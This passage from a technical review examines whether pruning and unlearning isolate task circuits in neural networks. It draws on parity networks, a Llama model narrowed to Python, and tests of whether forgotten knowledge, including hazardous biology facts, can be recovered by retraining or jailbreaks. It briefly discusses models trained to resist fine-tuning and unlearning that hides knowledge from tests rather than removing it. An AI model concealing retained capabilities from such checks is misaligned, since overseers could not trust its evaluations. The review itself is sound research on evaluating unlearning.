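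The composite circuit also contains parts that the simpler tasks don't use. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports the effect of ablating the components found in the circuits for composite tasks but not in those for the matching atomic tasks. In a sparse model trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy on the five composite tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. So a model can become less accurate at the harder skill and keep the simpler ones, as one would expect if the harder skill builds on them.

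But a network doesn't always build a harder skill on a simpler one, even when it could. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extended the parity task so that each harder question combines the answer to a simpler question with one new parity. They then varied only how often each kind of question appeared in training. The networks learned the simpler questions first when the harder ones were about as common. When the harder ones were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, and the pattern of losses was consistent with learning each harder question directly instead of building on the simpler one.

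Minniti and colleagues inferred this from the order of learning and the shape of the loss curves, not from the circuits themselves. If they are right, a task's circuit can include the circuits for simpler related tasks in one network but not in another. A researcher then can't decide in advance whether the circuit for two-digit addition should include single-digit addition, because that could depend on how often each kind of sum appeared in the training data.

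### Pruning a parity network

For the pruning trial, Michaud and colleagues used 18 task bits and six control bits with three positions each. They trained networks with two hidden layers on eight subtasks in two families: {0}, {1}, {2} and {0,1,2}, and {3}, {4}, {5} and {3,4,5}. The families have no task bits in common, so the problem doesn't require them to share neurons. They aimed to keep {0,1,2} and lose {3,4,5}.

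The trial had four steps.

1. Find each hidden neuron's ablation score on {0,1,2}.
2. Delete neurons in order, starting with the lowest score.
3. Retrain what is left for 1,000 steps on {0,1,2} alone, without letting the deleted neurons return.
4. Check whether a small amount of training can bring back {3,4,5}.

The procedure doesn't use the other family until the last step, so it prunes without a forget set. With step 2 alone, accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly as the researchers removed neurons. Retraining in step 3 let them prune much further and still recover the subtask.

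#### Why the retraining stopped at 1,000 steps

Recovery training normally undermines premise 3, that unlearning leaves the task's machinery as it was. To deal with this, Michaud and colleagues limited the retraining to 1,000 steps on composite examples alone, which they argue is too few to learn {0,1,2} from scratch. If a pruned network regains the subtask in that time, some of the machinery for it must have survived the pruning.

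This is a clever use of a task that is unusually hard to learn in isolation, but the argument needs a control. The evidence that composite subtasks are slow to learn alone came from 16 positions out of 64, whereas {0,1,2} uses nine out of 18. The retraining runs for 1,000 steps of 5,000 samples each. With the control bits fixed, there are only 262,144 possible inputs, so each one appears about 19 times on average, which might be enough for some memorising. Training an untrained network of the same size for the same 1,000 steps could settle the matter by showing whether its accuracy stays at chance.

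Even with that control, a successful recovery would show only that some of the original mechanism survived. Suppose pruning spares the neurons that compute the three atomic parities but destroys the ones that combine them. During retraining, the network then has to learn only the parity of three bits, which is easy, and it returns to full accuracy with its original first stage and a new second one. Michaud and colleagues write only that the mechanisms were "somewhat preserved", and the result doesn't support a stronger claim.

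#### Entanglement between unrelated subtasks

The researchers pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on {0,1,2} by retraining. In many of these networks, a little training also brought back part of {3,4,5}, but in others {3,4,5} was permanently lost. The researchers repeated the trial with five network widths and several random seeds, and the outcome varied greatly with the seed, which sets a network's starting weights. This may be because some neurons had high ablation scores on most of the eight subtasks, including subtasks from both families.

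So premise 1 can hold in one network and fail in another with the same design and abilities. Unlike addition and subtraction, the two families here have nothing in common, yet they were often entangled, apparently because training gave the network no reason to keep them apart. If an unwanted ability survives every attempt to prune it, a researcher therefore can't conclude that it is related to the task. Someone working on a large language model usually has only one training run to study, and can't repeat the experiment with other seeds to find out.

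#### The group-lasso penalty

Michaud and colleagues then took the trained networks and trained them for 10,000 more steps on {0,1,2}, this time with the group-lasso penalty. A dense tangle of connections became sparse. When they scored and pruned the neurons again, they could remove more of them than before without losing {0,1,2}, and they could not bring back {3,4,5} at any level of pruning. That suggests the penalty had already removed the other family before the pruning began. (They show pruning curves for many networks without the penalty but for only one with it, so it is hard to say how reliably this works.)

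This is the best evidence in any of their experiments for premise 2, that everything else was removed. The evidence for premise 3 is weaker. The extra training used 20 million samples, four times as many as the 1,000-step retraining, so the limit that made the earlier recovery informative no longer applies. The penalty also rewards rearrangement.

The narrowed network may also have lost part of the original mechanism without losing accuracy. The original network had to use the control bits to select which positions to count. During the extra training, control bits 0, 1 and 2 are always on and the others are always off, so training doesn't reward the network for using them. It may output the parity of the same nine positions whatever the control bits are. Someone who studied this network would then see how it computes a parity, but not how the control bits determined which parity the original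 computed. The acronym models in the section on pruning had the same problem.

Sparsity penalties also help separate tasks other than parity. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, including a + b, ab and a(a + b). For each rule, they kept roughly the quarter of the weights that most affected that rule's answer and disabled the rest. In networks trained without a penalty, the remaining weights could compute the rule only partly. With a penalty on the absolute size of every weight, a much smaller set of weights computed its rule nearly as well as the full network and did worse on the other rules. A penalty on squared weights was less effective.

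The separation developed mainly in the deeper layers, while the first layer remained largely shared. A score for how far each important weight served a single rule reached 0.88 in the deepest block of hidden weights with a strong penalty, compared with 0.28 without one. Shi and colleagues applied their penalty throughout the original training, so it shaped the mechanism from the start. The penalty used by Michaud and colleagues raises doubts about premise 3 because they applied it to a mechanism that already existed.

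### Even digits

Between the parity networks and the language model, Michaud and colleagues ran a short experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with a network of 2,400 hidden neurons that recognises all ten digits and tried to make a smaller one that recognises only the even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning, with or without the group-lasso penalty, needed less data for a given number of neurons than distillation or training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning consistently got below 25 hidden neurons, about 1% of the original number. The researchers didn't test the small networks on odd digits, so the result doesn't bear on premise 2. It doesn't help much with premise 3 either, because a network that has lost 99% of its neurons and then been trained to 97% accuracy could easily have learned a new way to recognise even digits.

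### A language model narrowed to Python

For the language model, Michaud and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, and the task was to predict the next token in Python files from GitHub. They measured the loss as the average of −ln p, in nats, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The original model's loss was about 1.3 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 27%.

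Because the model has so many neurons, the researchers ranked them by attribution score. The loss rose quickly when they deleted even a small share of the lowest-ranked feed-forward neurons. They tried two remedies. The first was to train on Python with the group-lasso penalty for 70,000 steps before pruning. The loss then started slightly higher but rose much more slowly as they deleted neurons. The second was to prune first and then train on Python to recover the lost performance. This also worked and took less training overall, so they used it for the rest of the experiments.

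The language-model experiments rely mainly on pruning and retraining. That makes sense if the aim is a small Python model, but it is a questionable choice for isolating a circuit. In the parity networks, pruning and retraining often left the unwanted subtasks recoverable, whereas the penalty removed them.

#### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

The researchers then compared three ways of making a small Python model.

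- They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, removing 50% to 95% of its feed-forward neurons and 50% to 90% of the dimensions of its residual stream, and then did recovery training. Removing a dimension means deleting every weight that reads from it or writes to it.
- They trained new models on Python from scratch, with sizes from about 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters.
- They trained new models to copy the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B on Python.

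The *Narrow AI* repository, which holds the models from these experiments, lists 100,000 training steps for the models trained from scratch and 20,000 for recovery after pruning. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models reached a clearly lower loss than either kind of new model. Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each size, and all the models could probably do better.

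The advantage of pruning is some evidence for a weak version of premise 3, that a pruned model begins with something useful that a new model lacks. But the Python experiment has no equivalent of the 1,000-step limit, because a network can learn Python gradually and lower the loss with each bit it learns, while learning part of a parity earns no partial credit. A quick recovery can therefore involve any mix of old and new machinery. Some of the head start may also come from general skills, such as reading English comments, rather than anything specific to Python.

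#### Random pruning

The most important result for circuit isolation is that when Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama's components at random, the model did about as well after recovery training as when they pruned by attribution score. In the comparison for which they give figures, each method removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions. The randomly pruned model started recovery training with a higher loss, but after 5,365 steps it was at 1.301 nats, and the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3.

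If both methods keep half the neurons and one chooses at random, the finished models will share only about half of their remaining neurons. Yet they predict Python equally well. A neuron's presence in the narrowed model is therefore poor evidence that the original used it for Python. At least when pruning is followed by this much recovery training, it does not follow from the premises that what remains is the task circuit.

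Michaud and colleagues think this happened because the features needed for Python are spread over so many neurons that no clear set of Python neurons exists, or at least none that attribution scores can find. That would count against premise 1 if the machinery it refers to has to be a set of neurons. Another possible explanation is that thousands of steps of recovery training are enough to rebuild whatever either method removes. The scores may also have been poor. The correlation between the logarithms of the attribution and ablation scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so choosing dimensions by score was probably not much better than choosing them at random.

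The breadth of the task matters too. A model may need most of its neurons to predict Python files, because they contain English, arithmetic, names and long-range structure. A narrower task, such as closing a quotation mark, might depend on a small set of neurons that random pruning would usually damage.

Later work has found that the choice of neurons does matter before any retraining. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned four Qwen2.5 models already specialised in mathematics or code. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how much more active each was on the model's speciality than on dialogue and questions about short passages. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons did less damage than removing random ones at every level tested, from 5% to 35%. When they removed the highest-ranked neurons instead, the models collapsed after losing about 10%.

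This is consistent with the Llama result, where the scored model was also ahead until recovery training closed the gap. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their selectively pruned models afterwards. The larger mathematics model fell from 94% to 58% when it lost 35% of its neurons, and fine-tuning brought it back to 74%. The larger code model fell from 85% to 43% and recovered to 68%. Repeating the Llama comparison would require fine-tuning the randomly pruned models in the same way.

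Their results also suggest that part of what recovery training repairs is superficial. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still got 69% of the problems right, but nearly all its outputs failed to stop properly or fell into repetition, often after giving the right answer. Fine-tuning reduced these failures to 23% of outputs. A model can relearn to stop without changing how it does mathematics, so recovery training could produce a large, quick gain and leave that mechanism intact. Only a comparison of the model's internals could show whether the mechanism had changed.

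### Performance outside the narrow task

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the digit networks or the language models outside the narrow task, and write that doing so would have made their work more complete. This is a serious gap for circuit isolation. Nobody knows whether the pruned Llama models had forgotten French, so these experiments provide no evidence on premise 2. The random-pruning result also makes it hard to guess, because if Python and other abilities use the same neurons, recovery training on Python may have preserved many of those abilities too.

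Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, measured both sides of the trade-off in a different kind of model, a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model has a large pool of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through a few of them. Jha took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, and kept only the experts with the strongest outputs on a mixture of 70% code and 30% general text. Jha did not retrain or otherwise change the remaining weights. The table gives each model's perplexity (lower is better) and the share of 164 Python problems it solved.

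| Experts kept | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0% |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0% |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% |

Removing half the experts raised perplexity by 2% on code and by 131% on general chat, though the same model lost 4.5 percentage points on a second set of coding problems. So removing components can damage other abilities far more than the chosen one, which is what the procedure needs. But a perplexity of 12 means the model still typically gives the right token a probability of about one in twelve, so much of its general ability remains. The general text in the mixture may have protected some of that ability.

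Random selection failed badly in this setting, in both the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google. The lack of recovery training may explain much of the contrast with Llama. The units also differ. A router can send code and chat to different experts, so experts have more opportunity to specialise than the neurons of an ordinary model, which all process every token.

Jha also tried ranking each expert by the ratio of its importance on code to its importance on general text, much like the ratio used in selective pruning. This identified the code-specific experts, but a model made of them wrote worse code. The more weight the ranking gave to this ratio relative to overall importance, the worse the result. The model needs its general-purpose experts to program, so the components specific to code are only part of what it uses to write code.

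The bottom rows of the table also show why relying on loss alone is risky. The model with a quarter of its experts had lower loss on code than the model with 37.5%, yet solved fewer problems. Michaud and colleagues compared their Python models only by loss. Two models at 1.3 and 1.301 nats could still differ in which programs they can complete, so the random-pruning result would be more convincing if they had also tested both models on coding problems.

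*Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) applies expert pruning to translation. The researchers chose which experts to keep by using translations from English into a single language, and the pruned models could also translate other languages. They interpret this as evidence of an isolated subnetwork for translation. They attribute the transfer mainly to different languages selecting largely the same experts, which also seem to support following instructions, formatting the output and keeping the text stable. A subnetwork that does all of that may be sufficient for translation without being specific to it. The researchers note that necessity also has to be considered. This could be tested by removing the shared experts from the full model and checking whether translation gets worse by more than summarising or answering questions does.

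## Testing whether the other knowledge is gone or only hidden

If a narrowed model's French is only suppressed, the leftover French parts can mislead anyone who studies the model as an addition circuit. A researcher may well assume that a neuron that used to detect French verb endings helps with addition, and come up with a mistaken explanation of how it does so.

Most of the tests below come from people concerned about misuse. A developer who removes bioweapons knowledge wants to know whether an attacker could recover it, so hidden knowledge that nobody could recover would be nearly harmless. It would still be a problem for an interpretability researcher, because the leftover parts make the task's circuit harder to isolate whether or not anyone can recover the knowledge.

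### Scores on the forget set

Accuracy on the forget set is the weakest test, because a small change near the end of a network can ruin its answers while leaving the earlier layers unchanged. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used six methods to make a six-billion-parameter model unlearn research abstracts and program code. All six lowered its accuracy on that material. After the researchers trained each model on the forget set again, accuracy for two of the methods returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

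Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether it also damages what the model was supposed to keep. Circuit isolation needs irreversible forgetting without that damage, which they found exceptionally hard to achieve, reporting only one apparent case. When they unlearned many batches in a row, some models' performance collapsed on both the forgotten and the retained material. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and worked examples in the prompt did not recover the knowledge in these models, but retraining did. Failure under prompting therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge.

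An average score can also hide differences between examples. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used circuits in the original model to predict which examples would resist unlearning. The resistant ones relied on longer and deeper paths through the network. On a benchmark of invented biographies, unlearning scored an average of 43.7 out of 100 across four methods for the examples they predicted would be hard, and 61.1 for the easy ones. A researcher should therefore check the best-remembered items in each block of the forget set as well as the block's average.

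Checking a model's intermediate layers is a better test than checking only its answers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most methods that edit a trained model, rather than retrain it from scratch, leave the unwanted information recoverable from those layers even when it no longer appears in the outputs.

### Resemblance to an untrained model

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, introduced a score that compares the model with a network whose weights are still random. It is called zero retrain forgetting, or ZRF:

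ZRF = 1 − average over the forget set of JS(model's predictions, untrained network's predictions)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In bits, it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. A ZRF score near 1 means the model responds to French much as an untrained network would. The score takes little compute because it doesn't require training a second large model for comparison.

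But ZRF still measures only outputs. The MaxEnt method described earlier trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens, which is roughly what an untrained network does. After that training, a model could have a ZRF score close to 1 with its French circuits intact. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) gives an example from image classification, in which each network had unlearned one class of image by imitating an untrained teacher. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% for eight of the ten classes tested, and 16% and 18% for the other two. After a relearning attack, it was between 70% and 98%.

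For circuit isolation, a very high ZRF score may even be a bad sign. A model trained only on sums would probably predict digits everywhere, even in the middle of a French sentence. If a narrowed model instead gives every token an equal chance on French text but still answers sums precisely, some part of it is distinguishing the two, and the unlearning may have added that part.

### Relearning time

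A relearning test is more informative if it measures how quickly the French comes back. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearning time as the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. It also describes a ratio called the Anamnesis Index:

AIN = relearning time of the unlearned model / relearning time of a model trained without the forget set

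The index compares how many training passes each model needs to bring its accuracy within a chosen margin of the original. If the unlearned model needs two and the other needs ten, the index is 0.2, and some information has probably survived. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning.

A relearning time is hard to interpret without a comparison model, which is the part of the test that takes the most compute. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained the comparison models themselves. One skill they studied was getting out of check in chess. Some models read complete games but received no training signal on the replies to check. Others learned the skill and then lost it through gradient ascent, misdirection of their internal vectors, or further training without that signal.

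When the signal returned, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target as the models that had once had the skill, even when both started from the same probability of making a legal move. Two models can therefore have the same forget-set score but very different amounts of hidden knowledge.

The ratio was 4 to 11 for a skill in writing molecules as strings of characters, but only 0.8 to 2.7 for making verbs agree with their subjects in web text. The unlearning had been less complete for verb agreement, however. The unlearned models still preferred the right verb form 61% to 74% of the time, while the never-trained models were at chance. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence of removal if the model can still partly do the task.

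Training a comparison model takes far less compute for circuit isolation than for ordinary unlearning, which needs a second large model trained on everything except the forget set. In circuit isolation, when the forget set stands for everything except addition, the comparison model can be a network of the same size trained only on sums. This network would learn French slowly, partly because it also lacks English. If the narrowed model learns French faster, the reason could be hidden French, hidden English, or abilities that the specification keeps on purpose, such as copying. Hidden French or English would count against premise 2, that unlearning removes the other machinery. The researcher could judge how much the deliberately kept abilities contribute by training the comparison network on them as well.

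### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The data in a relearning test contain the answers, so it can be hard to tell how much of the model's knowledge survived unlearning and how much came from the retraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others.

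They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model would have learned that instead, and its weights would have been slightly different. If unlearning truly removes the date, the difference has to disappear as well, so that nobody could work out the year from the final weights. In symbols, with Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure, removal means

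I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment.

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 is no help with the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them, using plain statements.
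3. Divide the facts at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V. In the experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T, now written as multiple-choice questions.
5. Test it on V.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold these facts, retraining on T should weaken that habit, and the facts in V should come back too. If the facts are gone, T contains nothing from which to rebuild them. The result is a recovery rate:

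recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Suppose the facts are dates and each question has four options (the scores here are invented). After retraining on T, the original model gets 126 of the 157 test questions right. The same retraining raises the unlearned model's score from 47, which looked like successful forgetting, to 113. The recovery rate is 113/126, or about 0.90.

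If every fact had gone, the rate would still be about 39/126, or 0.31, because guessing gets about 39 of the questions right. Subtracting the guesses from both scores, as the forget ratio does, gives (113 − 39)/(126 − 39), or 0.85. So the model has recovered about 85% of what the original knew beyond chance, from training that never mentioned any of the facts in V.

Deeb and Roger ran each test with two choices of V, which gives a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points. They also tried several learning rates and kept the best score on V, which biases the results slightly towards finding recovery. As a control for this bias, they took a model that had never seen a set of randomly generated birthdays, trained it on T, and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

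### Pretrained facts and added facts

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers, mainly on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The facts came from three sets: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The model had learned all of these facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training, on general text. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on every set.

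Retraining brought the dates back even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Someone trying to narrow a model to sums therefore can't count on removing its hidden French by accepting a larger loss of accuracy on sums.

The results were different for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers first had to add by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) because they could not have been in the pretraining data. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, so most of this information seems to be gone. After RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

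An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining also recovered the birthdays, but its dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday. A conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and when Deeb and Roger replaced them and reran the experiment, the result reversed. The correction didn't change the findings on pretrained facts, but it is a reason to distrust tests that use facts added by fine-tuning, such as the invented biographies in the NPO experiments.

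Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. But the birthdays are also random, unlike the other facts, and with only one such dataset it is hard to know which difference matters. Either way, tests for circuit isolation should use facts learned in pretraining, because nearly everything in the forget set comes from there.

The researchers also checked that their test could find information they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden birthdays to 83%.

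RMU's results are consistent with a 2024 study of an RMU model, which found that much of the effect came from a large meaningless vector that the model added to the residual stream when it read hazardous text. Blocking that vector restored fluent answers and much, but not all, of the lost knowledge. Deeb and Roger also point out that simple classifiers trained on an RMU model's internal vectors fail to find the knowledge, even though jailbreaks can still extract it. Inspecting the vectors can therefore miss information that is still in the weights.

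### Recovery without the forgotten material

Hidden knowledge can return even when the retraining data contain none of it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular pictures, lowering accuracy on them to about 50%. Further training on only the retained pictures brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% throughout, so the recovery could not have come from the retained pictures alone. In the chess experiments, Marosi and Antal trained models on everything except replies to check. Models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent regained most of it within 12 steps, while models never trained on the skill hardly changed.

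*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines what unlearning does to the weights of two-layer networks small enough to read directly. Each network was trained to detect whether an input satisfied at least one of a set of clauses, which are rules such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". A clause appears in the first layer as a group of large positive weights from its variables.

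The researchers made each network forget one clause by gradient ascent, by distillation into a student without data on the clause, or by subtracting a task vector from the network's weights. The task vector was the change in weights after training a copy of the network to become better at the clause. They chose settings that made the network stop detecting the clause but left it able to detect the others. The table gives the results for clauses that shared no variables. In the second column, 0 means the stored clause structure hadn't changed direction and 1 means it no longer resembled the original. The other columns give the median number of passes through the data before the network again detected the forgotten clause 80% of the time.

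| Method | Change in stored clauses | Retrained on the forgotten clause | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 37 (46% of runs recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 14 (83% of runs recovered) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | No run recovered within 60 |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer detected the clause, but its weights still encoded it almost exactly as before, so the clause had only been suppressed. Kodama and colleagues also compared how the weights moved during recovery with how they had moved during the original erasure. Both movements lay along nearly the same line, even when the retraining data was unrelated to the forgotten clause. Their measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line, but the clause came back, so retraining was presumably undoing the erasure.

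The result is a reason for caution about recovery training, although nobody can read a large language model's weights in this way and its French is surely not stored as tidily as a clause. A researcher who prunes a model, checks that its French is gone, and then trains it on sums to restore its accuracy could bring some of the French back. The effect may be small because sums have so little in common with French, but the tests for hidden knowledge still have to come after the last round of training.

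### The objection that a gap can refill

A model might relearn knowledge quickly even if that knowledge had been removed. Suppose an ideal procedure cut French out of a model and left everything else untouched. The remaining components would still be set up to send signals to the missing part and use its output, so training on a few French sentences might be enough to rebuild it. Someone using a relearning test would then wrongly conclude that the French had only been hidden.

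Roger replies that such a gap shouldn't reassure anyone, because if a little training can turn it into the missing knowledge, someone else may be able to extract that knowledge too. For example, if every fact in a model were replaced with its opposite, the model would also lack the original facts, but anyone who noticed the pattern could recover them by reversing the answers.

This reply is quite strong for separate facts because of how the retraining test is designed. Training a model on the date of Pac-Man can't make it answer 1975 rather than 1973 for Juan Carlos unless something in its weights still favours 1975, so the knowledge is still there, though perhaps in an unfamiliar form.

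The objection is stronger for skills, because a model can work out part of a skill from related material. Marosi and Antal found that chess models never trained to escape check could also learn to do so with little training. The most advanced checkpoints needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new network would, not counting a short warm-up. This advantage was largely specific to the real rule, since the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens when the researchers scrambled the labels of the correct moves. General experience of chess had evidently prepared the models for a rule they had never been taught.

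So learning French in 1% of the usual time wouldn't show that a narrowed model had kept any French. Learning it several times faster than a suitable model never trained on French would be much better evidence. In the chess experiments, both kinds of model had the same general training to build on, and the models that had previously learned the skill still learned it 5 to 20 times faster.

### Interpreting a pass or a fail

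A model fails the retraining test if its accuracy on V rises well above that of a control model that never knew the facts. Failure means that the information was still in the weights, so the whole narrowed model is not an isolated circuit for addition. The test doesn't show where the information was. It could have been in leftover components that addition never uses, or in components that addition and the facts share.

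To investigate, a researcher can find the components that the recovered facts depend on and ablate them in the narrowed model as it was before retraining. If the model still adds as well as before, the researcher can remove those components and run the test again. If it gets worse at addition, addition and the facts are entangled, and the components may belong in the circuit after all. The check is imperfect because retraining may have moved the facts to new components.

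A pass shows only that this amount of retraining on these facts didn't bring the others back. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss information if each fact is hidden in a different place, because recovering one fact would then not help recover another. A pass can also result from poorly chosen training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model trained specifically to resist fine-tuning, and after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as by fine-tuning the original model. An interpretability researcher doesn't usually face someone trying to fool the test, but an unlearning objective can reward hiding knowledge even if nobody intends it to.

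The test also works for only part of the forget set in the addition specification. It needs pieces of knowledge that are independent of one another, which Deeb and Roger say are hard to find for a capability such as coding. It would suit the factual questions, and it might suit French vocabulary if the researcher leaves out words that resemble English words or each other. For French grammar and Python, the researcher would have to measure relearning time instead and compare it with that of the network trained only on sums.

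Researchers can also use these tests to compare methods for finding components. Suppose two methods each identify 1,000 neurons as responsible for French. A researcher deletes each set from a separate copy of the original model, deletes 1,000 random neurons from a third copy, and retrains all three on a little French. All three might do badly at first. If French returns as quickly after one method's deletions as after the random ones, that method probably found neurons that carry French to the output but missed most of those that store it.

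## Testing whether what remains is the original mechanism

A narrowed model can add correctly, fail at French, and pass a relearning test, yet add differently from the original. This can happen in three ways. Recovery training may build a new procedure for adding (replacement). The model may keep the old procedure but carry it out with different components (relocation). Or the original may contain several subnetworks that can each add, and narrowing may select one that the original hardly uses.

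After relocation, a researcher can still learn how the original model adds, but not where in the network it does so, and after replacement the researcher can learn neither. Selection is harder to judge because the surviving subnetwork was part of the original model, but its role there is unknown.

### Replacement

An early study by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, gave some reason to think that further training seldom builds anything new. They knew in advance what their small transformers could do, because they had either compiled each one from a program or trained it on an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a model that could count how often one letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount,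 so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

The models usually kept the old ability and learned a small transformation on top of it, which the researchers call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often undid the wrapper, and a few steps of training on the original kind of data also restored the old ability. However, these models were intact rather than heavily pruned, and the learning rates were low.

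Even if recovery training reuses the original addition procedure in this way, the wrapped procedure differs slightly from the original. For example, if every sum in the recovery data needed a carry, the model could learn to always add a carry, and a researcher could mistake this shortcut for part of the original mechanism. Testing each carry group separately, as the specification for addition requires, would reveal the shortcut.

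### Relocation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, a group that includes the researchers behind CLUE, tracked task circuits in two models of seven and eight billion parameters during fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they estimated the effect I of every connection on the model's answer, and compared it with the effect before training:

circuit distance = Σ |I_after − I_before|

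They scaled the result to make tasks comparable. They also measured circuit stability by finding the circuit twice in the same model, each time from a random fifth of the data, and correlating the two rankings of connections.

Circuits changed in every task tracked, and connections involving attention generally changed more than those involving feed-forward blocks. On a task that requires continuing a repeated pattern, the paper's distance measure of this change was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for feed-forward components. On a set of factual questions, the distances were 1.20 and 0.41.

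Circuits changed even when the researchers trained the model only on examples it already answered correctly. Attention distances for the three tasks trained this way were between 0.80 and 1.07, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for tasks that the model had initially done badly. Recovery training on sums could therefore disturb the addition circuit even if accuracy on sums is already perfect.

However, circuit distance is an imperfect measure of relocation. If training made every connection in a circuit stronger, the distance would be large even though no component had changed its role. Sampling also adds to the distance, since attention stability was only 0.80 to 0.85 in the runs on already-correct examples, meaning that two samples of data gave somewhat different circuits even with the same weights. To find out how far training moved a circuit, researchers should first measure the distance between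 two extractions from the untrained model.

Training only the components in a mechanism's circuit can still move the mechanism. *Navigating by Old Maps* tested this kind of training on arithmetic by freezing everything except 800 components from the circuit. It worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random, and it moved the circuit further than unrestricted training did. The researchers' explanation is that the model would otherwise have come to rely on some of the frozen components, so training had to find a way around them. Recovery training after pruning can also change only the components that remain, so it may move the mechanism more than one would expect.

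### Rival subnetworks

Narrowing can select the wrong mechanism even when it involves no further training. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

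Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the name task. They searched for what they call sheaves, sets of connections that can do the task with every other connection set to zero. A sheaf is close to a narrowed model before recovery training. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both preferred the right name every time. In 20 searches without the penalty, each from a different random starting point, only 20 connections appeared in every sheaf.

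The two sheaves are less independent than their small overlap suggests. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, and the sheaves share twice that. Removing the first sheaf from the full model also lowered accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second sheaf remained. The search rewarded sheaves whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains the drop. Still, the full model can't necessarily use a subnetwork as a backup just because that subnetwork can do the task alone.

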